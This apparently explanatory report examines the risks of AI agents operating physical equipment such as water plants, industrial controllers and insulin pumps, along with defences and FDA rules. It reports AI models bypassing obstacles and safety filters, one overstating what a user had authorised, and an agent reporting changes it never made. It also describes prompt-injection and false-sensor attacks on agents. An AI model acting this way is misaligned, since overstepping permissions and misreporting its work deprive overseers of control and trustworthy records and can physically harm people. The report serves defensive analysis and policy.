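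Those counts make the physical harm look larger than it was. More than 30 of the affected systems were in Minnesota, but the state counted every system where investigators confirmed malicious activity, even if the water never stopped (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Experts suspected Iran, though the US government had not officially blamed anyone by mid-August.

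CISA warned that even well-run utilities might have exposed controllers, because operators, vendors and contractors had installed undocumented mobile modems. A company that supplies an AI agent could easily add another undocumented connection for its own support staff. The equipment's owner should find out about any such connection before the agent starts work.

Changing a default password takes minutes, but fixing a controller's software is much harder. Mike Searight, a former chief information officer for the city of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify each fix, that installing it may mean taking the plant offline, and that sometimes no fix exists. Some of the equipment is decades old. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association has kept remote technology out of his system because he thinks it would cost too much to keep it updated and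 secure.

The attack on Poland's energy sector shows that age is not the only cause of weak security. On December 29, 2025, during snow and low temperatures, an attacker damaged control equipment at the points where wind and solar farms join the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, found default passwords on much of that equipment and remote access that needed only a password. Some of the controllers could check whether new firmware was genuine, but the check was off by default and none of the owners had turned it on. That version of the check also had a flaw that could let an attacker bypass it. Leaving protections off made the attack easier, and updating the equipment would not by itself have turned them on.

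### Displays that mislead

Stuxnet was malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. At Natanz it changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so they had no reason to stop the machines.

Dragos reported in July 2024 that attackers' commands had also made heating controllers in Lviv work from inaccurate measurements. The city's heating company needed almost two days to correct the problem, in temperatures below freezing.

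False readings have since become common in attacks on more ordinary targets. The FBI's advisory describes attackers altering the data on operators' screens at several American sites. *CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems* reports that attackers also manipulated the readings of internet-exposed gauges, which measure how much liquid is in a storage tank. An operator who believes that a full tank is half empty may reasonably add more liquid and cause a spill.

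A person at the plant has some protection against false readings, because someone who doubts a screen can walk over to the machine and listen to it, or phone a colleague standing next to it. An AI agent usually has only the data, so even careful reasoning can lead it from false readings to a harmful command. The read-back in Joo and Kim's filter would not help if an attacker controlled the PLC, because the PLC supplies the value that the filter checks.

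An agent might be better than a tired operator at spotting crude falsification because it can compare hundreds of readings at once. It might notice, for example, that a pump reported to be running at full speed is drawing no power. Recordings of real operation, like those Stuxnet replayed, are harder to catch because the readings agree with one another. Detecting them requires at least one sensor that reports by a separate path, which an attacker who controls the main controller cannot alter.

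### When the safety system is the target

In August 2017 a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia shut down unexpectedly. Investigators found that attackers had loaded their own code into its safety instrumented system. A mistake in the code caused the safety controllers to detect a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the attack.

The American Hospital Association relayed a government alert that called Triton the first attack designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and loss of life. Stuxnet had already caused physical damage, so Triton's new danger was to people. With control of the safety system, the attackers could have let a later fault lead to an explosion or a toxic release.

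The safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but staff had left it in a position that allowed changes. In a 2026 advisory, the FBI was still telling owners of one brand of PLC to turn this kind of switch to "run". For an AI agent, a switch like this is better protection than a password, because no software can turn it.

Attackers can also remove protections from an ordinary controller. At one American site, the FBI found that attackers had loaded an altered program that kept the equipment running as usual but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The advisory also describes changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so that a system could become dangerous without the operators knowing. A safety limit that exists only in the PLC's program does not protect against someone who can rewrite that program. NSA's *Defending Against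 an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warns that attackers are now using AI to develop their tools, which lowers the skill they need, and that their targets include safety controllers.

After Triton, it is hard to justify letting an agent adjust a plant's safety limits, even to avoid expensive shutdowns from false alarms. The safety system is there for when the main controls are wrong, and an agent that can change both could make the same mistake in both. The agent can still receive readings from the safety system, as long as the link is one-way.

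### Getting back to work by hand

On the morning of July 27, 2026, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump was not working. The city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it relied on its water tower. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000 near Minneapolis, crews kept the water system running throughout a similar attack, with no effect on water levels or quality.

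Earlier attacks on American water systems had ended in much the same way. TechTarget reports that attackers changed pump settings, turned off alarms and locked operators out, and that some tanks overflowed slightly. According to CISA, most of the victims switched to manual control and quickly recovered.

Braham could recover by hand because the tower held enough water to give the workers time, the pump could run without its usual controls, and somebody knew how to run it. Not every site has all three. Electricity grids store little power, so customers in Ukraine had no power until crews reached the substations. The Ukrainian companies were still working under constraints two months later, because the attackers had also damaged the companies' remote-control equipment.

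The Polish wind and solar farms did not need this kind of rescue, because the turbines and panels kept generating under local control after the attack cut their link to the grid companies. This was partly luck, since CERT Polska says the attacker had enough access to put generation at risk too. It also calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. Causing a national blackout is harder when power comes from many small generators instead of one large one, though this is less reassuring if the same AI agent operates all of them.

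A second Polish heating plant, which serves about 50,000 people, came closer to failing its customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how an attacker stopped the plant's controllers and locked the operators out of them, shutting down a steam turbine and the water treatment that supported it. The operators began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs while the attacker was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. The attacker had come in through a private mobile network that many operators would have trusted because it was separate from the internet.

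These recoveries depended on people who operated the equipment often enough to remember how. An AI agent would take over the routine work that keeps them in practice. Chris Hughes, whom McLaughlin quotes, is one of only two water and wastewater operators in Cavendish, Vermont. A town that size might see an agent as a reason not to replace the second operator when he retires, and would discover only during the next attack that it needed a second person who could run the equipment by hand. A utility that uses an agent should schedule regular periods of manual operation and count the staff time as part of the agent's cost.

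Agents may also help with defence. The cyber security expert Jake Braun and his partners are working with Vanderbilt University to train AI agents to protect water systems from attackers in real time, with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Small utilities badly need the help, but an agent that can disconnect a controller or change its settings could also stop the water by mistake, so it needs the same limits as an agent that runs the pumps.

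### Attack or mistake?

On February 8, 2021, the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had hacked into the water plant at Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. He said an operator had seen the cursor moving on his screen three days earlier as somebody raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add a little lye to make water less acidic, but large amounts cause burns. The operator immediately restored the old value. The sheriff added that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would probably have caught the change first.

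Federal agencies repeated this account in an advisory the same week, and Oldsmar became a standard example of an attack on drinking water. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside, and that the operator praised for catching the change had probably made it himself by hitting his keyboard. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. An intruder remains possible, but the evidence is too weak to count Oldsmar as an attack.

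The Polish heating plant made the opposite mistake. Contractors were doing maintenance there on the day of the attack, so the plant assumed that one of their engineers had caused the shutdown and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other incidents that day. The Saudi plant also mistook an earlier shutdown, in June 2017, for an equipment fault and restarted with the attackers still in its systems.

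If a plant used an AI agent, investigators looking into an unexplained change would have to consider whether the agent made a mistake or was tricked by an outsider, as well as whether an outsider sent the command directly or an employee made a mistake. When the Polish operators reset the controllers to keep the heat on, they erased the logs. This was a reasonable tradeoff, but it slowed the investigation. A plant with an agent should therefore record every command on a separate machine, where neither the agent nor a controller reset can erase the record.

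Some protections work even when nobody knows who was responsible. In October 2026 attackers tampered with the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, forcing freezers into continuous heating and defrosting. *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers* (Arghire, 2026) also reports attacks on fridges and freezers in European blood banks. *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (IntelFusions, 2026) summarises the advice that five US agencies gave in response. It includes setting reasonable limits on setpoints, similar to the dose limit on the Animas pump, and raising an alarm when a value goes outside those limits.

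If the reported figures are right, the Oldsmar plant's software accepted a setpoint 111 times the usual one. A limit of twice the usual dose would have blocked that setpoint regardless of who sent it.

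## How can an AI agent come to send a wrong command?

Abbott, Medtronic and the water utilities mostly repaired their equipment to keep strangers out, and an AI agent with a valid login is not a stranger. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Device security has mostly asked whether a command comes from an authorised source.
2. An agent that operates a device is an authorised source, because otherwise it could not do its job.
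3. An agent can send a harmful command, either because someone has misled it or because it has made a mistake.
4. So proof that a command came from the agent is not proof that the command is safe.

The first premise has exceptions, such as interlocks and the dose limit on the Animas pump. The second premise holds for any agent at the third degree of access or above. Researchers and manufacturers have now published a good deal of evidence for the third premise.

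In addition to authentication, most systems have authorisation rules, which limit what each user may do after logging in. The login only determines which limits apply, so protection against a wrong command depends on the limits themselves. An account that may set humidity between 3% and 7% is safe only if every value in that range is safe at all times.

Whether a command is safe often depends on what the machine is doing. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of a request to run a machine at 100 revolutions a minute. The request is acceptable when the light curtain, a beam that detects someone reaching into the machine, is clear, but dangerous when the beam is blocked. A checker that receives only the text of the request has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. If it instead guesses, allowing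 the request with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe case and 1 − *q* in the dangerous case, so on average it still gets only one of the two right.

Taukoor and colleagues tested four small open models on 15 such pairs. Without readings from the machine, no model got more than one pair right, even when given the safety rules. One model allowed everything and another refused everything. With the readings added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. A simple program that applied the rules necessarily got all 15, because the same rules had supplied the correct answers. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, so their scores don't reliably indicate how a leading model would do. The proof, however, applies to any checker without access to the machine's state.

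### Are human operators any different?

People also send wrong commands. A nurse can misread a chart, a caller can trick an engineer, and the operator at Oldsmar probably raised the lye setpoint himself by accident. Hospitals and water plants manage even though they have never been able to rely on a login to make a person's commands safe, so an agent may not need more safeguards than a person does.

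Wrong commands are an old problem, and engineers invented interlocks to guard against them. But hospitals and plants built their other protections, such as training, shift handovers and second signatures, around the ways people fail, and agents fail in different ways.

One difference between an agent and a human operator is how fast they can send commands. Suppose a safety device fails once in 100 times it is needed. If an operator sends one dangerous command a year, the device will let one through about once a century. If an agent sends one a week, the device will let one through about every two years. This can happen even if the agent is no more careless than the operator, because it may send many more commands. A minimum time between changes, like the one in Joo and Kim's filter, removes much of this difference.

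Scale is harder to deal with. A con artist has to fool operators one at a time, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If hundreds of water utilities bought the same agent, one false bulletin about chlorine could reach all of them in a morning.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes one copy less effective at checking another. Two checkers that each miss 1 dangerous command in 100 will both miss the same command only once in 10,000 if their mistakes are independent, but once in 100 if they always make the same mistakes. In general, if each checker misses a share *p* of dangerous commands and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). In this example, a correlation of one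 half gives about 1 in 200, which is much closer to the rate for one checker than for two independent ones. ARPA-H's supervisory agent would therefore be more useful if it ran on a different model from the clinical agent.

The comparison between human operators and agents is less one-sided on accountability. Investigators can question an operator, and the employer can retrain or dismiss one. An agent's explanation is weaker evidence because the agent may report changes it never made, as one did at Joo and Kim's plant. But a plant can record everything an agent read before it acted, and no such record exists for a person.

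Agents also have advantages, since they don't get tired and can check every command against a long list of rules. An agent may well make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, but it could still be more dangerous overall if its rare mistakes happen at every site at the same time.

### Instructions hidden in messages and signs

A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so it can mistake one for the other. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robot teams, distinguishes two versions of prompt injection. In the direct version, the attacker alters the task before it reaches the agent, for example by breaking into the job queue. In the indirect version, the task is genuine, but the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it, such as on a printed notice on a counter or a label on an appliance.

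In a hospital, an indirect prompt injection could arrive in a referral letter or a patient's message. In a factory, it could arrive in a repair request or a photograph of a control panel. The attacker would not need a password or network access. The hospital can't simply stop the agent from reading such material, because reading it is much of the agent's job.

In the best-known demonstration with physical effects, Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked assistants based on Google's Gemini models with text in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The attacks opened an apartment's windows, switched on its boiler and turned off its lights. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), covers 14 attack scenarios, most of which affected only data, and rates 73% of the threats it analysed as a high or critical risk to users. That percentage measures how serious the researchers judged the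 threats to be, not how often the attacks worked.

Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and worked with the researchers on fixes before they presented the results that August, according to Android Authority. After the fixes, the researchers lowered their rating of the risk to between very low and medium. Google's security team said it had not seen such attacks outside research, DIGIT reports. Google could reduce the risk centrally, without visiting homes, which is an advantage over pacemaker makers. But homeowners depended on Google to do so, because the boiler accepted any command from the assistant.

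Robots that read their surroundings through a camera have a similar weakness. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025) placed misleading signs where a vision-and-language model would see them. In simulation, up to 95.5% of attacks succeeded against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system, and 72.8% against a drone choosing where to make an emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87%. These are the attacker's best results, obtained with signs the researchers had refined by computer. Plain signs often failed. The models tested included GPT-4o, which is now old.

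*When Prompts Control Robots* gives another reason for caution about such figures. It describes its success rates as an upper bound because its experiments fed the hostile text directly to the robots' language models, without a camera having to read it first.

### How often do the best models fall for it?

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, though the rates depend heavily on the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has a benchmark built from attacks that worked in public competitions. It estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts will succeed in a given scenario. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same week, reports 8.5% for that model, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's comparison puts Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash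 at 9.2% and most other leading models between 24% and 53%. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

A fixed set of attacks flatters a model, because a real attacker can adapt. Anthropic therefore also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan's software or human testers had refined against earlier Claude models or the test cases themselves. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1:

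| Task | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Writing code, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 0% |

The safeguards are programs that inspect what the model reads and, when it is browsing, also what it is about to do. The 56.87% figure comes from a stress test. The attacking software had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with every attempt.

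These tests covered harms such as stolen data, destroyed files and unauthorised payments. None involved a pump or a valve, so nobody can say with confidence how the rates would apply to physical equipment. A plant's agent may read much less outside text than one that browses the web, which should reduce the risk. But even the 1.0% rate would be poor for an insulin pump, because an attacker with 15 chances to plant a message would redirect the agent in one scenario out of a hundred, and could try many hospitals.

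### False and outdated readings

An attacker can also falsify the measurements an agent relies on without changing its instructions. *RIPA* (2026) tested this on robots controlled by a language model, using false readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The attack succeeded every time. In one case, the model accepted readings that showed nearby obstacles in seven of the eight directions around the robot, even though they did not match its real surroundings. The paper concluded that current controllers of this kind do not check one sensor against another, or a reading against the one before it.

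Lviv's heating failure was a larger case of the same problem. Filters that look for suspicious wording would probably miss a false distance or temperature, because it contains no instruction. But ordinary software can compare readings from two sensors, and a plant can add this check without changing the agent.

An accurate reading can do the same harm if it is out of date. One of Taukoor and colleagues' test cases is a mixing tank whose inlet valve is allowed to open when the tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full. Suppose an agent reads 50%, then spends several minutes on other work while a colleague fills the tank by hand. When the agent opens the valve, the tank overflows, even though the agent reasoned correctly from what it knew. A command filter can prevent this by taking its own reading immediately before it passes the command on.

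### Old faults with no attacker

Software sent wrong commands to medical equipment long before language models existed, most notoriously in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. Two recent recalls of insulin pump apps show how it happens now.

The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that the wearer can control from a phone. In late 2023 its maker, Insulet, discovered that the Android app ignored a decimal point if it was the first character typed. An entry of ".2" units became a request for 2 units, and ".20" could become 20. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* puts the possible overdose at 10 to 100 times the intended amount. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, and the FDA counted two injuries and no deaths. Insulet released a corrected version on December 7, and from December 20 the app would not work without the update.

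The wearer was supposed to catch the mistake on the confirmation screen. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) told customers that the app was safe to use because the system would always deliver the amount they confirmed. The pump accurately carried out a properly authorised command, and could have killed someone by doing so. According to the FDA's recall record, Insulet had to correct its iPhone app for a similar fault in May 2025. If wearers changed their phone to a region that writes decimals with a comma, the app could read 0.1 unit as 1 unit.

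An agent that ordered doses could trigger the same fault by writing a number in a form that the pump's software misreads. The agent might be better than a tired parent at noticing that 0.2 had become 2. But if it sent the dose directly from one program to another, there might be no confirmation screen to read, and if it approved its own doses, no person would see the number.

Unit errors are similar and can be larger, since confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose a thousandfold. A fixed limit will catch most errors of that size, but it will not catch a dose meant for a different patient, because an ordinary adult dose could be within the pump's limits and still be dangerous for a child.

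Tandem's fault could cut off a wearer's insulin without involving a wrong dose. On February 12, 2024, the company released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app, which lets wearers view and partly control their t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash repeatedly, with the phone restarting it each time. Each restart sent more Bluetooth traffic to the pump, draining its battery, and the pump could shut down early. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* covers 85,863 US devices and reports 224 injuries and no deaths as of April 15.

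Tandem's battery fault injured far more people than Insulet's dosing fault. Tandem's recall had about one reported injury for every 380 devices, compared with about one for every 14,000 in Insulet's. Injury reports are incomplete, and the two recalls ran for different periods, but part of the reason is probably that a wrong dose appears on a screen, while a user can easily sleep through a draining battery. An agent that requested a pump's status too often could do the same damage, even with the lowest level of access, which only lets it read data. A device needs to limit how often anyone may contact it, as well as what they may order it to do.

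Tandem's first fix did not fully work. In August the company warned that some batteries were still draining and released another version. In October, according to the FDA, it asked customers to delete and reinstall the app.

More testing would help only up to a point. In its account of research on infusion pumps, the FDA explains that design errors in software are hard to detect and that thoroughly testing a whole system is beyond the state of the art for all but the simplest systems. It recommends tools that examine every path a program's code could take. Those tools suit a command filter, which is short and follows fixed rules. They are much less useful for a language model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than code an engineer can read.

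Work with AI can also damage equipment more directly. In 2026, a security company accidentally destroyed an industrial controller during an AI-assisted test, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test*.

### Pursuing a task too far

An agent that understands its task and its data correctly may still do harm by trying to get around an obstacle. OpenAI tested how its models react to obstacles such as a message denying them access. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts.

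OpenAI tested both models on a separate set of simulated office tasks that it had made deliberately ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended result, such as an unauthorised payment, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for the older model. Instructions about when to ask the user for approval more than halved the older model's rate but lowered GPT-6 Astra's only to 3.0%.

When Anthropic monitored use of its new model inside the company, it found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These workarounds served the user's task and no separate goal. An agent that adjusts a process every five minutes acts about 105,000 times a year, so at a rate of 1 in 10,000 it would overstep about ten times a year.

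The persistence that makes an agent useful can also lead it to try another command when one is refused. Joo and Kim's agent, for example, turned to the humidity setpoint after the filter had refused a change to the drying rotor. The filter limited both setpoints, so the second attempt was harmless. If it had limited only the rotor, the agent might have pushed the humidity as far as the equipment would go. Because different setpoints can have the same physical effect, the engineer has to work out what could overheat or overflow and limit every setpoint that could cause it.

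### When the vendor changes the model

A hospital that spends months testing an agent may end up using a different one. The vendor may replace the model openly, or the model may change within a single task. If a safety filter on Claude Fable 5.1 flags a request as touching on certain cybersecurity or biological subjects, an earlier model answers instead. Anthropic counted these substitutions in its tests of prompt injection. In the hardest coding test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

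On the Gray Swan benchmark, by contrast, the older model did no worse than the new one. Coding triggers the cyber filter unusually often, so a hospital's agent, which would mostly do other work, might rarely be switched to the older model. But questions about infections or a controller's faults could plausibly trigger the filters too, and a buyer who tested only the new model would not know how the older one behaves with the hospital's pumps.

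Refusing all changes would also be a mistake. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a hospital that had stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept an agent about three times as vulnerable as GPT-6 Astra. A hospital can reasonably ask for notice of a new model, a record of which model produced each command, and time to repeat its own tests. Its pumps also need limits that still hold when the vendor changes something without warning.

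### A defence that does not depend on the sender

If an attacker, a typing error and a new model can all produce the same harmful command, the device needs a check that every command must go through, whatever its source. Some designs have no such check. Taukoor and colleagues cite a spray-coating machine on which a language model changes values directly, though its designers note that they could add a check.

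*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a better arrangement on a laboratory machine that builds mirrors from very thin layers of material. The agent's requests go through the same interlocks as the operator's panel buttons, so anything that would stop the operator also stops the agent. The agent also cannot alter or select the measurements that people use to judge its work. Nobody has yet tested this protection against a deliberate attack. It also doesn't check whether a request will produce a good mirror, so the agent can still make a useless product without harming the machine.

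When a command's safety depends on circumstances, the check must take them into account. *TwinGridShield* (2026) proposes such a check for power grids. The agent holds no credentials for the switches and can only propose an action. A monitor first confirms that the proposal uses a permitted command, names the right kind of target and stays within range. A computer model of the grid then predicts the result, and the monitor releases the command only if the predicted state meets a list of safety conditions.

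The researchers prove that no released command will break those conditions, on three assumptions: every command goes through the monitor, the equipment obeys only commands the monitor has released, and the prediction is exact for the listed quantities. Good engineering can come close to meeting the first two, but predictions for a real grid are never quite exact, so the conditions need a margin. The guarantee also does not cover wrong measurements, an outdated map of the network, or dangers missing from the list.

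A check that uses more information can therefore catch more mistakes, but it can fail if that information is false. A fixed maximum dose needs no readings, so it works even when every sensor is wrong. It makes sense to have both, with the fixed limit set at the point where injury becomes likely and the other check applied to doses below it, using readings that the agent did not supply. A dose meant for a different patient could still pass both checks. To prevent that, the pump would have to confirm which patient it is attached to, for example by requiring a nurse to scan the patient's wristband.

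## What do the FDA's rules require, and do they reach an agent?

Since 2019 the FDA has had rules for pumps that take dosing commands from outside software, including what a pump must do when the connection drops. The maker of an AI agent has to follow rules like these only if the agent is legally a medical device, which depends mostly on what the maker intends the agent to do.

### When software is a medical device

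Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to change how the body works. A general language model is therefore not a device, but a product that uses the same model to set insulin doses is. The FDA infers the maker's intention from the product's advertising, instructions and design, and from how the company sells it. A product does not become a device merely because its maker knows that some customers use it to treat a disease.

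Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing systems and some tools that advise health professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's advisory, explains that the FDA considers whether an advisory tool supports a professional's judgment and lets the professional check the basis for its recommendation. An agent that suggests a dose to a doctor and shows its reasons might be excluded. One that advises patients cannot be, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. If an agent sends commands straight to a pump, there is no professional judgment for it to support. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from another law firm, gives control of another medical device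 as an example of an agent function that meets the definition.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, the strictest, whatever its risk. Its maker can ask for a lower class through the De Novo process, and if the FDA agrees, it sets "special controls", which are requirements specific to that kind of device. Later makers can use a quicker route, the 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

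### Legal duties for connected devices

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new "cyber devices" since March 2023. A cyber device can connect to the internet, contains software that its maker validated, installed or authorised, and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts a device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet. Nearly any agent that is a medical device and commands a pump would meet all three conditions.

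A company that applies to sell a cyber device has three main duties:

1. It must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device is on sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outside researchers.
2. It must design and maintain the device and related systems so that there is reasonable assurance of their security. It must also supply updates, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable weaknesses and as soon as possible for critical ones.
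3. It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

The requirement to supply updates works better for ordinary software than for an AI agent. An update can permanently secure an unprotected radio link if the hardware allows it, but retraining a language model only makes prompt injection less likely to succeed. A maker could therefore give the FDA better assurance by limiting the commands the agent can issue than by promising a more resistant model.

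The bill of materials has a similar gap. It is mainly meant to help a maker or hospital find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw in a common component affects a particular device. For an agent, it might list the language model's name and version, which wouldn't show how the model behaves with a pump. The list would also be wrong as soon as a cloud provider replaced the model without telling the device's maker.

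### What the FDA only recommends

Much of the detail that manufacturers follow comes from nonbinding guidance. The main example is *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which covers applications to sell a device. The FDA reissued it in February 2026 to match its new quality-management regulation. The guidance recommends that makers model the threats to the whole system, test the device by trying to break into it, and describe how it authenticates users, logs events and recovers from an attack. A maker may use other methods if they satisfy the law, but few will want to have to justify them to the official reviewing their application.

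The guidance advises makers to rate a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents are a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack. The FDA and Steven Zweibel disagreed over Abbott's pacemakers because of this problem. The guidance also recommends that makers show how one attack could harm many patients at once. For an AI agent, that analysis should include an attack through a message sent to every hospital that uses the agent, as well as an attack on the maker's servers.

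For devices already in use, the FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, divides risks into controlled and uncontrolled. A risk is controlled if the protections in place keep the chance of harm to patients acceptably low. The maker can then fix the weakness in a routine update, usually without reporting it to the FDA. If the risk is uncontrolled, the FDA expects the maker to act quickly and normally requires it to report what it does.

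To encourage fast repairs, the FDA does not intend to enforce that reporting requirement if four conditions hold. The maker must know of no serious injury or death from the weakness. Within 30 days of learning about it, the maker must warn customers, suggest temporary protections and plan a repair. Within 60 days, it must distribute a tested fix. It must also belong to an organisation that shares information about such weaknesses. Medtronic could not have used this exception for the MiniMed 508, because it had no fix to distribute.

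An agent's maker may not know whether this timetable applies. An overdose involves a security weakness if a hidden instruction in a referral letter caused it, but is an ordinary malfunction, covered by the rules on defects and recalls, if the agent misread its input. Investigators at Oldsmar likewise never fully settled whether an outsider was involved. A cautious maker would start the 30-day clock whenever it could not rule one out.

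### Pumps built to take orders from other software

The closest precedent for an agent that controls a pump is a pair of device categories the FDA created in 2019 for products from Tandem, an American pump maker. In October 2018 Tandem asked the FDA to classify a version of its t:slim X2 insulin pump that could take commands from separate dosing software. In February 2019 the FDA created the first category for it, the alternate controller enabled pump. Tandem then applied for Control-IQ, the software that calculates the doses, and in December 2019 the FDA created the second, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. Both categories are in class II.

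The pump's special controls are in the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), and those for the dosing software are in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

| Subject | Pump (21 CFR 880.5730) | Dosing software (21 CFR 862.1356) |
|---|---|---|
| Partner devices | The maker shares the pump's interface specification and has a procedure for checking that partners follow it | It takes glucose readings only from sensors, and commands only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this kind of system, unless the FDA accepts an alternative |
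| Secure communication | Authenticated pairing, and secure, accurate and reliable data transfer | The same, plus specifications for the phone or other device that runs the software |
| Commands | The pump receives, carries out and confirms them | The software sends them and receives the confirmations |
| Data outside the specified bounds | The pump keeps operating safely | The software keeps operating safely |
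| Lost connection | Treatment stays safe, for example because the pump returns to a pre-programmed rate | Treatment stays safe, and the software handles and logs whatever happens during the gap |
| Records | Drug delivery, commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connections | Commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connections |
| Evidence | Tests of accuracy, reliability and safe use | Clinical data, tests of safe use and, if the FDA asks, data collected after sale |

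The FDA split the system in two, which let different companies supply the pump and the software. In January 2023 it cleared Tidepool Loop, dosing software that a nonprofit had developed from a system patients had built. Patients who once had to look for an old, insecure pump could now, at least in principle, use a secure one that accepted another developer's software.

In these rules, "confirmed" means that the pump has signaled to the software that it received and carried out a command. Both keep a record. Confirmation doesn't require a person to approve the dose. With an agent in control, the confirmation would be reliable evidence of what the pump did, and better evidence than the agent's own account, but it would come too late to stop a wrong dose.

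The rules for the pump also give little protection against a wrong dose within its normal range. The pump must handle data outside the specified bounds, and its maker must publish its largest and smallest doses, but the FDA does not set a maximum suited to the individual patient. The FDA relies on the dosing software to get the amount right, so it requires clinical data for that software and mainly accuracy tests for the pump. An AI agent that replaced Control-IQ would hold the most trusted position in the system. A fixed dose limit would therefore matter more, and the maker would have to add it as one of its own risk controls.

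The rules are stricter about loss of communication. The makers have to test what happens during an interruption and after it, when a delayed command might reach a patient whose blood sugar has changed. An agent that is slow to act on a reading can also send an outdated command over a working connection, so its maker would need to give each command an expiry time.

The required records would show that an agent ordered four units at 3:10 and that the pump delivered them, but not why the agent ordered them. Neither list includes the glucose reading behind a command, the messages the agent had read, or the version of its model. The lists are minimums, so an agent's maker could record all three, and would need to in order to tell prompt injection from an ordinary mistake.

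Tandem's later recall exposed a risk that the FDA had not listed. In 2024, Tandem's phone app contacted the t:slim X2 pump so often that the battery ran down. The pump has to report its battery level to connected software, but the FDA's list of dangers, which includes insecure data, conflicting commands and radio interference, does not include software draining the battery this way. A rule can require makers to control the dangers they have identified, but new kinds of software bring dangers that nobody has thought of.

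The FDA also requires the maker of dosing software to agree with the makers of connected devices on who will report injuries, handle complaints and investigate failures. This requirement would suit agents well, because a system with an agent might involve a pump maker, an agent maker, a language-model company and a hospital. Without such an agreement, each could reasonably assume that another was investigating a failure.

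### What the FDA proposed for generative AI

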